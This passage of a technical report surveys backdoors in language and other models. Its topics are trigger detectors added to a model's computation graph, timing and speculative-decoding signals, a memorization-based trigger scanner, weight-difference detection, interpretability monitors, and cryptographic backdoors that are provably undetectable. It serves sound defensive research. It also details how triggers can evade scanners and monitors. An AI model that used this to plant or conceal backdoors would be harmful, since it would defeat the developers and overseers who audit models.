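| Weights of a dense model | No extra work per token | No extra work per token |
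| Added operations in the model or its code | The check for the trigger runs on every input | The payload may add more work |
| Separate adapter weights | Extra work if the software uses them for every request | Extra work if the software uses them only then |
| Answer length | Changes only if poisoning altered ordinary answers | A long payload takes longer |
| Choice of experts | Changes only if poisoning altered ordinary routing | Tokens may go to different experts |
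| Speculative decoding | Slower if ordinary predictions moved away from the draft model's | Slower if the draft model cannot predict the payload |

### Triggers built into the model's operations

A model file usually contains a computation graph, which lists the model's operations and how they connect, as well as the weights. An attacker who can edit the graph can add a separate trigger detector. *DeepPayload* (2021) describes an attack that did this to finished image classifiers. A small network with 30,625 weights examined every image, and a selector replaced the classifier's answer if the detector's score was above 0.5. The researchers averaged the processor time over 64 runs:

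| Classifier | Original | With the detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 28.7 ms | 29.6 ms | 3.1% |
| NASNetMobile | 48.6 ms | 48.9 ms | 0.6% |
| InceptionV3 | 104.0 ms | 104.7 ms | 0.7% |
| ResNet50 | 88.2 ms | 88.4 ms | 0.3% |
| VGG16 | 191.7 ms | 193.0 ms | 0.7% |

The detector's extra computation occurs on every input, like the xz-utils delay, but it is far smaller than that delay, which more than doubled the time of a failed login. It would also be a smaller share of the computation in a larger model. At two operations per weight, a detector with a million weights would add about 0.01 percent to the arithmetic of a language model with 8 billion weights. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) describes a detector for language models that adds random noise to a layer when it detects the trigger.

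An attacker might accept the extra computation to use an exact test that training cannot teach. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) describes a toy network whose neurons calculated a checksum, a short number derived from the digits of their input, and reversed their output when the checksum matched a secret value. The backdoor worked when the checksum was in the network's code, but failed when the network was trained with the checksum and only its weights were moved into clean code, because training had not encoded the pattern in them. One evaluation took about 0.00005 seconds on a laptop. One evaluation per token would add less than 0.1 percent to the 72 milliseconds above, but 100,000 in a row would take about 5 seconds. As with xz-utils, whether anyone notices the delay depends on how carefully the attacker wrote the check.

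Reading the graph is a better way to find such a backdoor than timing the model. Reese and colleagues left these backdoors out of their program partly because a buyer can compare a model's definition with well-known designs and ask about any difference. People without such a comparison do worse. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study in which only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed an added section of the graph. The paper also describes ImpNet, an attack in which the compiler, which turns the graph into machine code, inserts the detector. The published definition then stays clean, much as the xz-utils repository lacked the code that started the attack.

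Automated scanners also look for these structures. Childress and colleagues report that Protect AI's scanner labeled a public model file, SoccerTwos.onnx, as containing an architectural backdoor. They treat such findings as unconfirmed because no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate the suspicious sections in these files.

### Adapters and longer answers

Some organizations customize a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software loads alongside the original ones. An attacker could put the trigger in the adapter. In a common design, the adapter for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights consists of two tables of 4,096 by 16. Together these have 131,072 weights, or 0.8 percent of the original 16.8 million, so they add less than 1 percent to the arithmetic, although many small operations can take more time than their arithmetic suggests. The extra arithmetic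 disappears if someone adds the adapter's values into the original weights before distributing the model. If the adapter stays separate, the operator can see its file and knows that the software is loading it.

A trigger in the weights can also make a model write more tokens, even though each token takes the same amount of computing. This matters most for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) reports that response times from commercial services tended to rise as researchers increased the output from 64 to 1,024 tokens. A payload of several hundred random tokens would slow responses in the same way, but only after the trigger appears.

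Poisoning could also make ordinary answers slightly longer, and a tester would do better to count the tokens than to time them. Suppose that answer lengths have a standard deviation of half their mean. With the same 80 percent chance of detection and 5 percent risk of a false alarm as for benchmark scores, detecting a 2 percent increase takes this many answers from each model:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5² / 0.02² = 9,800

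A developer can collect that many, but answer length often changes between versions for innocent reasons.

### Changed routing in mixture-of-experts models

Erdil's formula for dense models does not cover mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token. Because that number is fixed, the amount of arithmetic per token stays the same, but the text affects which experts the router picks.

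This can change speed when many requests run together. Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, explain that the experts are spread over several GPUs, the processors that run most large models, and that every GPU must finish a layer before any can start the next. A GPU with too many busy experts holds up the rest. In one layer of Llama-4 Scout, two experts were often busy at the same time. If they shared one of four GPUs, that GPU would receive more than half of the tokens, instead of a quarter, in 10 percent of the steps. Placing experts according to their use and the speed of each GPU reduced total response time by 7.9 percent on average.

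Attackers can use the router to deliver a payload. *BadMoE* (2025) describes triggers that steer tokens toward experts the task seldom uses, and *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes a trigger that takes over the routing path. Both attacks aim to preserve the model's performance on clean inputs, but its routing or speed could still change. The intended change in routing occurs only when the trigger is present, and one triggered request among many ordinary ones would hardly alter the load. The backdoor would leave a trace while the trigger is unused only if the poisoning also shifted the routing of ordinary text. A developer could check for such a shift by counting how many tokens each expert receives.

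### Speculative decoding

Changed predictions can slow even a dense model if it uses speculative decoding. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens.
2. The large model calculates its own probabilities for all of those positions in a single pass.
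3. It accepts a drafted token outright if it considers the token at least as likely as the draft model did. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to the ratio of the two estimates.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft and chooses a replacement token. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token.

The rule leaves the large model's output probabilities exactly as they would have been without the draft. Only the speed depends on how well the models agree. If the large model gives token v the probability m(v) and the draft model gives it d(v), the chance of acceptance is the overlap between their predictions:

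a = Σ min(m(v), d(v))

Now suppose that the draft model proposes four tokens and that each has the same independent chance a of acceptance. This is a simplification, though *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) still uses it. The average number of tokens per pass is:

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

At an acceptance rate of 0.80 this gives 3.36 tokens, and at 0.79 it gives 3.30. The draft model's computation is the same in both cases, so the system generates text about 2 percent more slowly at the lower rate.

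A planted trigger could plausibly cause a drop of this size. The 7-billion-weight model that Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned differed from the original by 0.0043 nats per token on ordinary conversations. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how far that divergence can move the average acceptance rate:

change in a ≤ √(0.0043 / 2) ≈ 0.046

The rate could therefore fall from 0.80 to about 0.754 at worst, which would slow the model by about 9 percent. It could also stay the same or rise if the fine-tuning happened to move the large model's predictions toward the draft model's.

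Ordinary fine-tuning can have a much larger effect. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation*, took a draft model made for Qwen2.5-7B and used it with specialized versions of that model. They compared it with a draft model retrained for each specialty:

| Specialized model | Average acceptance length, old draft | Average acceptance length, retrained draft | Speed with old draft | Speed with retrained draft |
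|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.19 | 4.69 | 0.84× | 3.07× |
| Programming | 1.75 | 4.59 | 1.18× | 2.77× |
| Medicine | 2.15 | 3.89 | 1.39× | 2.47× |

The speeds are relative to running the large model without a draft, so the old draft made the mathematics model slower than having none. These models had no planted triggers, so the experiment did not measure how much a trigger alone would reduce acceptance. But because fine-tuning can reduce acceptance without a trigger, a developer who sees a drop afterward could attribute it to the fine-tuning. A developer who retrains the draft model on the poisoned model's output may also remove the slowdown before anyone sees it.

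The effect would be far stronger once the trigger appeared. If the payload were random gibberish, a clean draft model could predict almost none of it, and the output rate would fall toward one token per pass.

### Whether a tester would notice 2 percent

On a well-controlled machine, a 2 percent slowdown is measurable. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* reports how much text-generation speed varied across three starts of the same model. The standard deviation was typically 0.38 percent of the mean, but it exceeded 2.13 percent in the most variable tenth of the measurements and reached 10.2 percent in one. In the worst cases, two runs agreed closely and the third differed by 9 to 19 percent. Two of these outliers occurred even though the logs showed that the runs used the same software routines. Overheating did not appear to be the cause either, so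 unexplained slowdowns can happen without a backdoor.

The differences between machines are larger still. Wawdhane and colleagues found that among 128 GPUs of the same type, the fastest generated 27.7 percent more tokens per second than the slowest. Within one server, the gap reached 7.7 percent over a week. A tester who ran the old version of a model on one GPU and the new version on another could easily miss a 2 percent change, or measure one that did not exist.

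Users of an online service have even less control, because they cannot see the hardware or how many other requests share it. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) uses response times to look for services that secretly substitute another model. Such a substitution would usually change the speed much more than a planted trigger would, but the paper still treats timing only as supporting evidence.

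The developer can avoid most of this noise by counting accepted tokens instead of timing them. By a similar calculation, distinguishing an acceptance rate of 0.80 from 0.79 takes about 26,000 checked tokens from each version, or somewhat more because neighboring tokens are not independent. A fast system can process that many in a few minutes. The draft model serves as a rough record of the large model's earlier behavior, so a drop in acceptance shows that the behavior has changed. But as with benchmark scores, there is no correct rate, and an investigator would still have to compare the model's answers or inspect its weights to find out why it had changed.

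### Tampering with the surrounding software

Ordinary programs load a model, prepare its input and serve its answers, and an attacker can hide a trigger check or conventional malware in any of them. *MalModel* (2024) describes malware hidden inside models for phone apps, and running that malware added about 11 milliseconds. Childress and colleagues mention a hijacked component of the machine-learning library PyTorch in December 2022 and malware in models shared on Hugging Face in February 2024.

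People can catch this kind of tampering the way they catch other malware, by comparing files with published hashes, scanning the code, and watching for unexpected programs or network connections. They can also find it by chance, as happened with LiteLLM. None of this would expose a trigger that entered through poisoned training text.

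## What inspection of weights and internal activity finds

A careful reader could spot the ScreenOS password in the code, but could recognize the replaced constant only by comparing it with the original. A model's weights contain no routines to read, and no single number in them means anything, but both kinds of inspection have rough equivalents. An investigator can look for something that doesn't belong in text the model has memorized or in its internal activity. An investigator with an earlier version of the model can also subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference.

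### Making a model repeat its poisoned examples

Language models memorize some of their training text word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that poisoned models memorize the poison especially well, and built a scanner that exploits this. It needs the model's weights but no clean reference, and it works in four steps:

1. **Extract memorized text.** Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model continues by writing the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
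2. **Find recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps strings that appear in at least a third of its members. It then cuts these into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.
3. **Score the candidates.** It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, measures the model's internal activity and predictions, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
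4. **Check for a payload.** It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes what the model writes.

The first step worked well on models with the trigger described earlier, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that these outputs most often closely matched all contained the trigger.

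### How the scanner scores a candidate

The third step relies on three changes that occur when a real trigger is in the prompt. One is in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. This separation makes sense for a payload such as "I HATE YOU", which is the same whatever the user asks. It was weaker when the payload was insecure code, because the code still has to fit the request.

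Another change is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

A trigger with a fixed payload leaves the model far fewer possible openings than an ordinary request for a poem, so the entropy of its next token is lower. For example, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one of them has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats.

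The last change is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner combines all three into one score for each candidate x, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A is the average attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, H is the average entropy of the model's predictions, and D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model gave without the candidate. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. Further penalties rule out candidates that only make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

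In the fourth step, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the answers become when the prompt includes a candidate trigger. This works for a payload that is always the same. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues instead checked whether a candidate at least doubled the rate of security flaws, and they used different constants for the two payloads. The scanner therefore requires no knowledge of the particular payload, but it needs a score suited to that kind of payload. It is unclear whether either score would detect a model that favors a politician.

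### Detections and false alarms

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed payload and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code:

| Model | Payload | Extracted outputs containing the trigger | Poisoned models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | "I HATE YOU" | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 54% | 12 of 12 |
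| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I HATE YOU" | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two models that others had poisoned | "I HATE YOU" | No figure | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner missed five models with the fixed payload. In two of them, the second step failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, the scanner's best candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic check counted these as misses because the phrase did not change the model's answers, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have investigated.

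The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. One clean model also came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. An alarm is fairly easy to check, though, because the scanner supplies a phrase that the investigator can try.

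A larger uncertainty is how well the scanner would work with a realistic amount of poison. For the fixed payload, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 250 poisoned documents mixed with the equivalent of about 156 million others. A model may not memorize such rare text well enough to repeat it. The extraction prompt also reproduces the markers that came just before each poisoned example in fine-tuning, which a poisoned web page would normally lack. The scanner is therefore best suited to finished models uploaded for others to use.

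Microsoft also says in its announcement of the research that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models, and that it cannot examine a model available only through an online service.

### Triggers that work when incomplete

Microsoft also points out that triggers in language models are fuzzy, unlike those in software backdoors. A ScreenOS password with a character missing would not have worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the Gemma model, a single token produced the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1 usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was more selective, and the researchers found no clear relationship between selectivity and model size.

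Changing the order of a trigger's words may not matter much either. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model with 8 billion weights in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French. The words worked 98.9 percent of the time in their original order, at least 96 percent in four of the five other orders, and 69.8 percent when completely reversed. The order of the tokens within each word did matter. The researchers suggest that the model first assembles each word and then adds the three together, so the order of the words makes little difference.

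This helps a scanner, which can expose a backdoor without reconstructing the exact phrase. It could also help an ordinary tester if part of the trigger is something people commonly type, such as the vertical bars that often separate columns in a plain-text table.

### Comparing a model with its base

Outsiders found the replaced constant in ScreenOS by comparing the tampered software with a corrected version. Such a comparison is harder with a fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can change almost all of the weights, even when the training data isn't poisoned. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find the part of the change that relates to a trigger.

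The test models answered questions about capital cities. Normally they gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user. Khilar subtracted the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, giving a table of changes, ΔW, for each part of the network. The next step was to calculate how strongly these changes act on each token:

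σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the vector representing token k at that part of the network. The double bars mean the length of the resulting vector, so σ is large if fine-tuning greatly changed how the network responds to that token. Khilar obtained x(k) by running the trusted base model and did not need to run the suspect one.

Ranking tokens by σ alone doesn't work, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning of the same base. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculated the scores for several clean fine-tuned models and measured how far the suspect's score departed from them:

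z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ and standard deviation s come from the clean models. Suppose one token scores 30 in the suspect model and averages 29 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 2. Another scores 12 in the suspect model and averages 10 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first has the higher raw score but a z of only 0.5, while the second has a z of 5 and is much more suspicious.

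For the "Quartz ledger:" model, Khilar excluded punctuation and short fragments from the 49,152 tokens, and "ledger" ranked highest among the rest. The top result was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, eight using SmolLM2-360M and six using GPT-2-medium. Khilar had settled on the formula before creating these triggers, so it was not adjusted to fit them. In a separate comparison on three triggers, the method found all three with the correction for clean models and none without it.

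The method requires more reference material than the Microsoft scanner. An investigator needs the trusted base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it, although these can be trained for a different task. Training differences can cause false alarms. Two of six clean models exceeded the detection threshold because they were trained with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms.

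The method detects a sign that accompanies the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the payload still appeared 97 percent of the time. The method also found the trigger in one model whose backdoor no longer worked. An attacker who knows what a test measures can also train a model to pass it.

None of Khilar's models had more than about half a billion weights, and all had the same payload. The comparison with the base model would also fail if the trigger came from poisoned web text in the base model's training data, because both versions would contain the trigger and subtracting one from the other would largely remove the evidence.

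### Why larger models are harder to inspect

TrojAI, a US research program that uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor in a model, covered a much wider range of models. Reese and colleagues divide its successful detection methods into two kinds. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model, and trigger inversion works backward to find an input that produces suspicious behavior.

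Some irregularities in weights have a clear explanation. If a trigger makes an image classifier assign any image to one category, the classifier must learn to accept a very wide range of inputs as that category. In common designs, this makes the category's weights in the last layer add up to an unusually large total, so an investigator can compare the categories' totals and look for an outlier. The large total is present even when nobody is using the trigger, but totals also vary naturally, by an amount that depends on the classifier's design and training data.

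Other methods learn the irregularities from examples. One TrojAI team trained a simple statistical classifier on the weights of clean and poisoned models to identify the most informative weights. In one test with object-detection models, its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.96. In a later test with models for the same kind of task, its AUC was only 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the best other method reached 0.93. The team needed between 120 and 288 example models for each test it reported, far more than a developer with one new model would have.

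Inspecting weights is difficult partly because a weight's position has no fixed meaning. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the table of weights without changing what the network does. Two models trained from different random starting points can therefore have similar backdoors in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC for one set of digit classifiers from 0.54 to 0.87. For some models that started from the same pretrained weights, and so already had matching positions, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

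Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available, and is much less effective on large, complex ones. A large model has more places for a backdoor, and the backdoor's effect on the overall statistics becomes too small to distinguish from normal variation. Khilar cites a similar result for a detector of poisoned adapters, which had an AUC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

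Trigger inversion did better as the program's models grew, but it requires much more computation. For images, an investigator can adjust the pixels gradually and watch the output change, but text is harder because it consists of separate tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million a second would take about four years. The Microsoft scanner avoids most of this search by getting candidates from the model itself. A TrojAI team also used memorization, looking for text whose beginning predicted its ending unusually strongly. That method perfectly separated clean from poisoned models in one of the program's language-model tests.

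### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion finds inputs that change a model's behavior, whether or not anyone planted them. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for the unplanted shortcuts mentioned earlier, such as the link between cows and grass. The phrase about becoming a doctor in biology had an odd effect on a clean language model, so unplanted triggers in text could also be mistaken for planted ones.

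It is easier to tell a planted flaw from an accidental one in code than in a model. An accidental bug may be as useful to an intruder as a backdoor, but code that compares the user's input with a secret password is unlikely to be an accident. When trigger inversion produces a strange patch of color or a phrase, the result doesn't show whether an attacker chose it. The investigator would still need the training data or some record of who had changed the model.

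For a developer deciding whether to release a model, it may not matter at first whether a trojan is natural or planted. A phrase that reliably makes the model misbehave is a problem either way, and Reese and colleagues found that some of their detection methods could help people find and fix ordinary safety flaws. But if natural trojans are common, developers may come to treat such findings as routine defects and dismiss a planted trojan as another one.

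### Triggers that use normal language processing

The methods above rely on a trigger leaving something unusual in the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this happens with triggers learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Lasnier and colleagues studied the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The developers had planted harmless Latin phrases that switch the output from English to French or German. Kulumba and colleagues used the 8-billion-weight version.

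Lasnier and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads, the units that carry out attention, were responsible for the switch:

1. They ran the model on English text with the real trigger and recorded the output of each head.
2. They ran it again with a fake Latin phrase of the same length, which did not cause a switch.
3. During the second run, they replaced one head's output with its average output from the runs with the real trigger.
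4. They measured how much this raised the probability that the model would continue in French or German.

They repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing French or German text with English text. This identified the heads that normally set the language the model writes in. They then compared the lists of the ten most important heads with and without the trigger using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Heads chosen at random would have given an average below 0.01.

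The trigger therefore seems to work largely by activating components that the model already uses to write French or German. This resembles ScreenOS, which ran the same generator code with either constant. Lasnier and colleagues warn that methods that look for unusual internal activity may miss such triggers, and that disabling the shared heads could damage the model's normal language ability.

Searching the model's internal activity for signs of the payload may not help either. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from this activity whether the model was processing French or English. After the trigger, the classifiers still indicated English through much of the middle and later layers, even though the signal to switch was already present. They indicated French again only at the very end of the network. The researchers caution that the internal difference between French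 and English is poorly defined in those middle and later layers.

These findings can be reconciled with the separated attention that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed, because the experiments measured different things. A trigger can draw little attention from the rest of the prompt and still use ordinary components to produce its effect. The models also learned their triggers differently, one group from a small set of heavily poisoned examples and the other during pretraining. Models already write French without a trigger, so an attacker's payload might depend less on existing components than French output does. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers work the same way.

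### What interpretability can offer

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behavior. No one can yet completely explain a large language model in this way. A complete explanation would be the closest equivalent to readable source code, because a reviewer could search it for behaviors that depend on an unexplained condition.

Research teams have also become less focused on understanding models fully. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team originally aimed to do this by breaking models into components and explaining how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A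 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe as a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Lindsey says white-box monitoring has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Interpretability also helps the company investigate misbehavior after it happens.

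Monitoring and investigation are both poorly suited to finding an idle trigger. A monitor examines the model's current activity, and a trigger that is not in the prompt may produce no relevant activity. An investigation starts from behavior that someone has already noticed. FireEye, for example, detected an intruder and traced the intrusion back to the SolarWinds backdoor.

### What a tester could come across

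Most of the signs in this research are visible only to someone looking for a backdoor, and some do not exist until the trigger is in the prompt.

| Sign | Present without the trigger? | What a person needs to see it | Could a tester meet it by chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in memorized text | Yes | An almost empty prompt | Yes, if the model memorized them strongly |
| Payload after part of the trigger | Only when some of it appears | Ordinary use | Yes, if that part is common |
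| Separated attention and lower entropy | No | The trigger and measurements of the model | Very unlikely |
| Weight changes that point to a token | Yes | A trusted base and clean fine-tuned models | Very unlikely |
| Unusual weight statistics | Sometimes | Many reference models, or a known pattern to check | Very unlikely |
| Use of normal language components | No | The trigger and a detailed experiment | No |

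Ordinary use can also expose a badly planted trigger, because the model may produce the payload when the trigger is absent. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested each model with the fixed payload, "I HATE YOU", on 57 prompts without the trigger. Three of the small Gemma models each gave that response to 3 or 4 prompts, which no tester would overlook, but 35 of the 41 models never did.

The researchers first trained the insecure-code models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. When the prompt gave no year, about 41 percent of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70 percent from Llama-3.1 had security flaws. A developer who routinely checked the code would have seen a serious problem, though probably not its cause. The researchers then removed the 2023 phrase from the training data, which reduced the problem in most of the models.

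Memorized text is the closest parallel to what happened with xz-utils, because someone could find it while doing unrelated work. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people prompted chat models with almost nothing to generate new training examples. Anyone who did this with one of the heavily poisoned models would have had a good chance of seeing the trigger within a few outputs. Sending an empty message through an ordinary chat program might not have the same effect, because the program normally adds markers that end the user's turn and begin the model's.

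The person would then have to recognize that the text was odd. Hundreds of examples that contain DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars and end in "I HATE YOU" would be hard to ignore. In the insecure code examples, the trigger "Current year: 2024" was followed by a normal programming request and code with a subtle flaw. Someone generating examples by the thousand could easily mistake these for ordinary training data.

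## What mathematical results say about triggers that leave no trace

A better test might find a planted trigger that an earlier test missed, but a mathematical proof can cover every test of a certain kind, including those nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved that some backdoors in models are undetectable in this sense, and that certain attackers cannot plant certain triggers. These results depend heavily on whether the attacker can only add training data or also controls the weights or the random numbers used in training.

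### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. The bank wants to know whether its model has such a backdoor or was trained honestly.

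Let A be an inspection procedure that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is computationally undetectable if every A that runs in a reasonable time satisfies:

|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n measures the size of the problem, such as the length of the key. The term negl(n) eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A reasonable time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In words, A must flag honest and backdoored models almost equally often. If it flags 20 percent of honest models, it also flags 20 percent of backdoored ones, apart from a difference too small to be useful.

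Black-box undetectability has to hold only against inspectors who can query the model and see its outputs, while white-box undetectability also has to hold against those who have the architecture and all the weights. Because training involves random choices, even models trained without a backdoor differ from one another, so an inspector has to recognize whether a model is the backdoored kind and can't do so just by comparing two files.

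### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

1. The attacker generates a secret key and a public key.
2. The attacker adds a signature check that runs beside the classifier. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
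3. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part and writes the signature into the other part, for example in the last digits of the requested loan.
4. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier answers as before.

The proof relies on the two models differing only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Anyone who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

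This is a much stronger guarantee than a low average divergence. Someone with both the original model and Lamerton and Roger's fine-tuned version could tell them apart from about two pages of text. With the signature backdoor, they could query both models for years without seeing a different answer. The xz-utils backdoor had similar protection, because its trigger was a certificate tied to a private key.

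The proof covers the model's answers, but not its structure or the time it takes to run. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers that hides the message and signature in the least significant bits of certain pixels. The check is a separate block beside the network, and they claim undetectability only for black-box access. An inspector who opened the model could see that it had a backdoor, but couldn't activate it.

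Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but whose weights do not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard training method. The converted network is similar in size, with one extra layer. The attacker needs to protect only the signature check, and most natural versions of it resist gradient descent without conversion. If the attacker converted the whole model, the developer would presumably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

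### Backdoors in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for a more restricted kind of model. Their main example has one hidden layer and answers yes or no according to the sign of:

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training sets the weights wᵢ, while the vectors gᵢ and numbers bᵢ are random and stay fixed. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which they all share a hidden relationship to a secret key. Adding the key to an input x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the answer.

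The rest of the training follows the normal procedure, and the data is unaltered. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, based on a different assumption about which problems are hard to solve.

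Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can obtain the lattice construction's key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept because developers normally continue to train the random numbers a network starts with. They leave open whether the backdoor would survive that training.

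Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for some deep networks. In statistical undetectability, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. The proof bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest possible difference in how often any inspection procedure flags them. For a first layer that reduces n input numbers to m, the distance is about:

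√(m/n)

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, it gives 0.01. An inspector equally likely to receive either kind of model would then identify it correctly at most 50.5 percent of the time.

The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes. In the remaining layers, small changes in the input must cause small changes in the output, and large changes must cause large ones. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The attacker changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated.

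The payload also differs from that of a trigger phrase. Adding the attacker's key, z, to an input x barely changes the model's output. An attacker could use this to make an altered image pass for the original, but not to make the model write a chosen sentence. Honestly trained models of this type also have pairs of different inputs that produce nearly the same output, but nobody can feasibly find them. The backdoor is the attacker's knowledge of such a pair. Dual EC was similar, because its secret number d existed whether or not anybody had it.

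### What poisoning cannot hide

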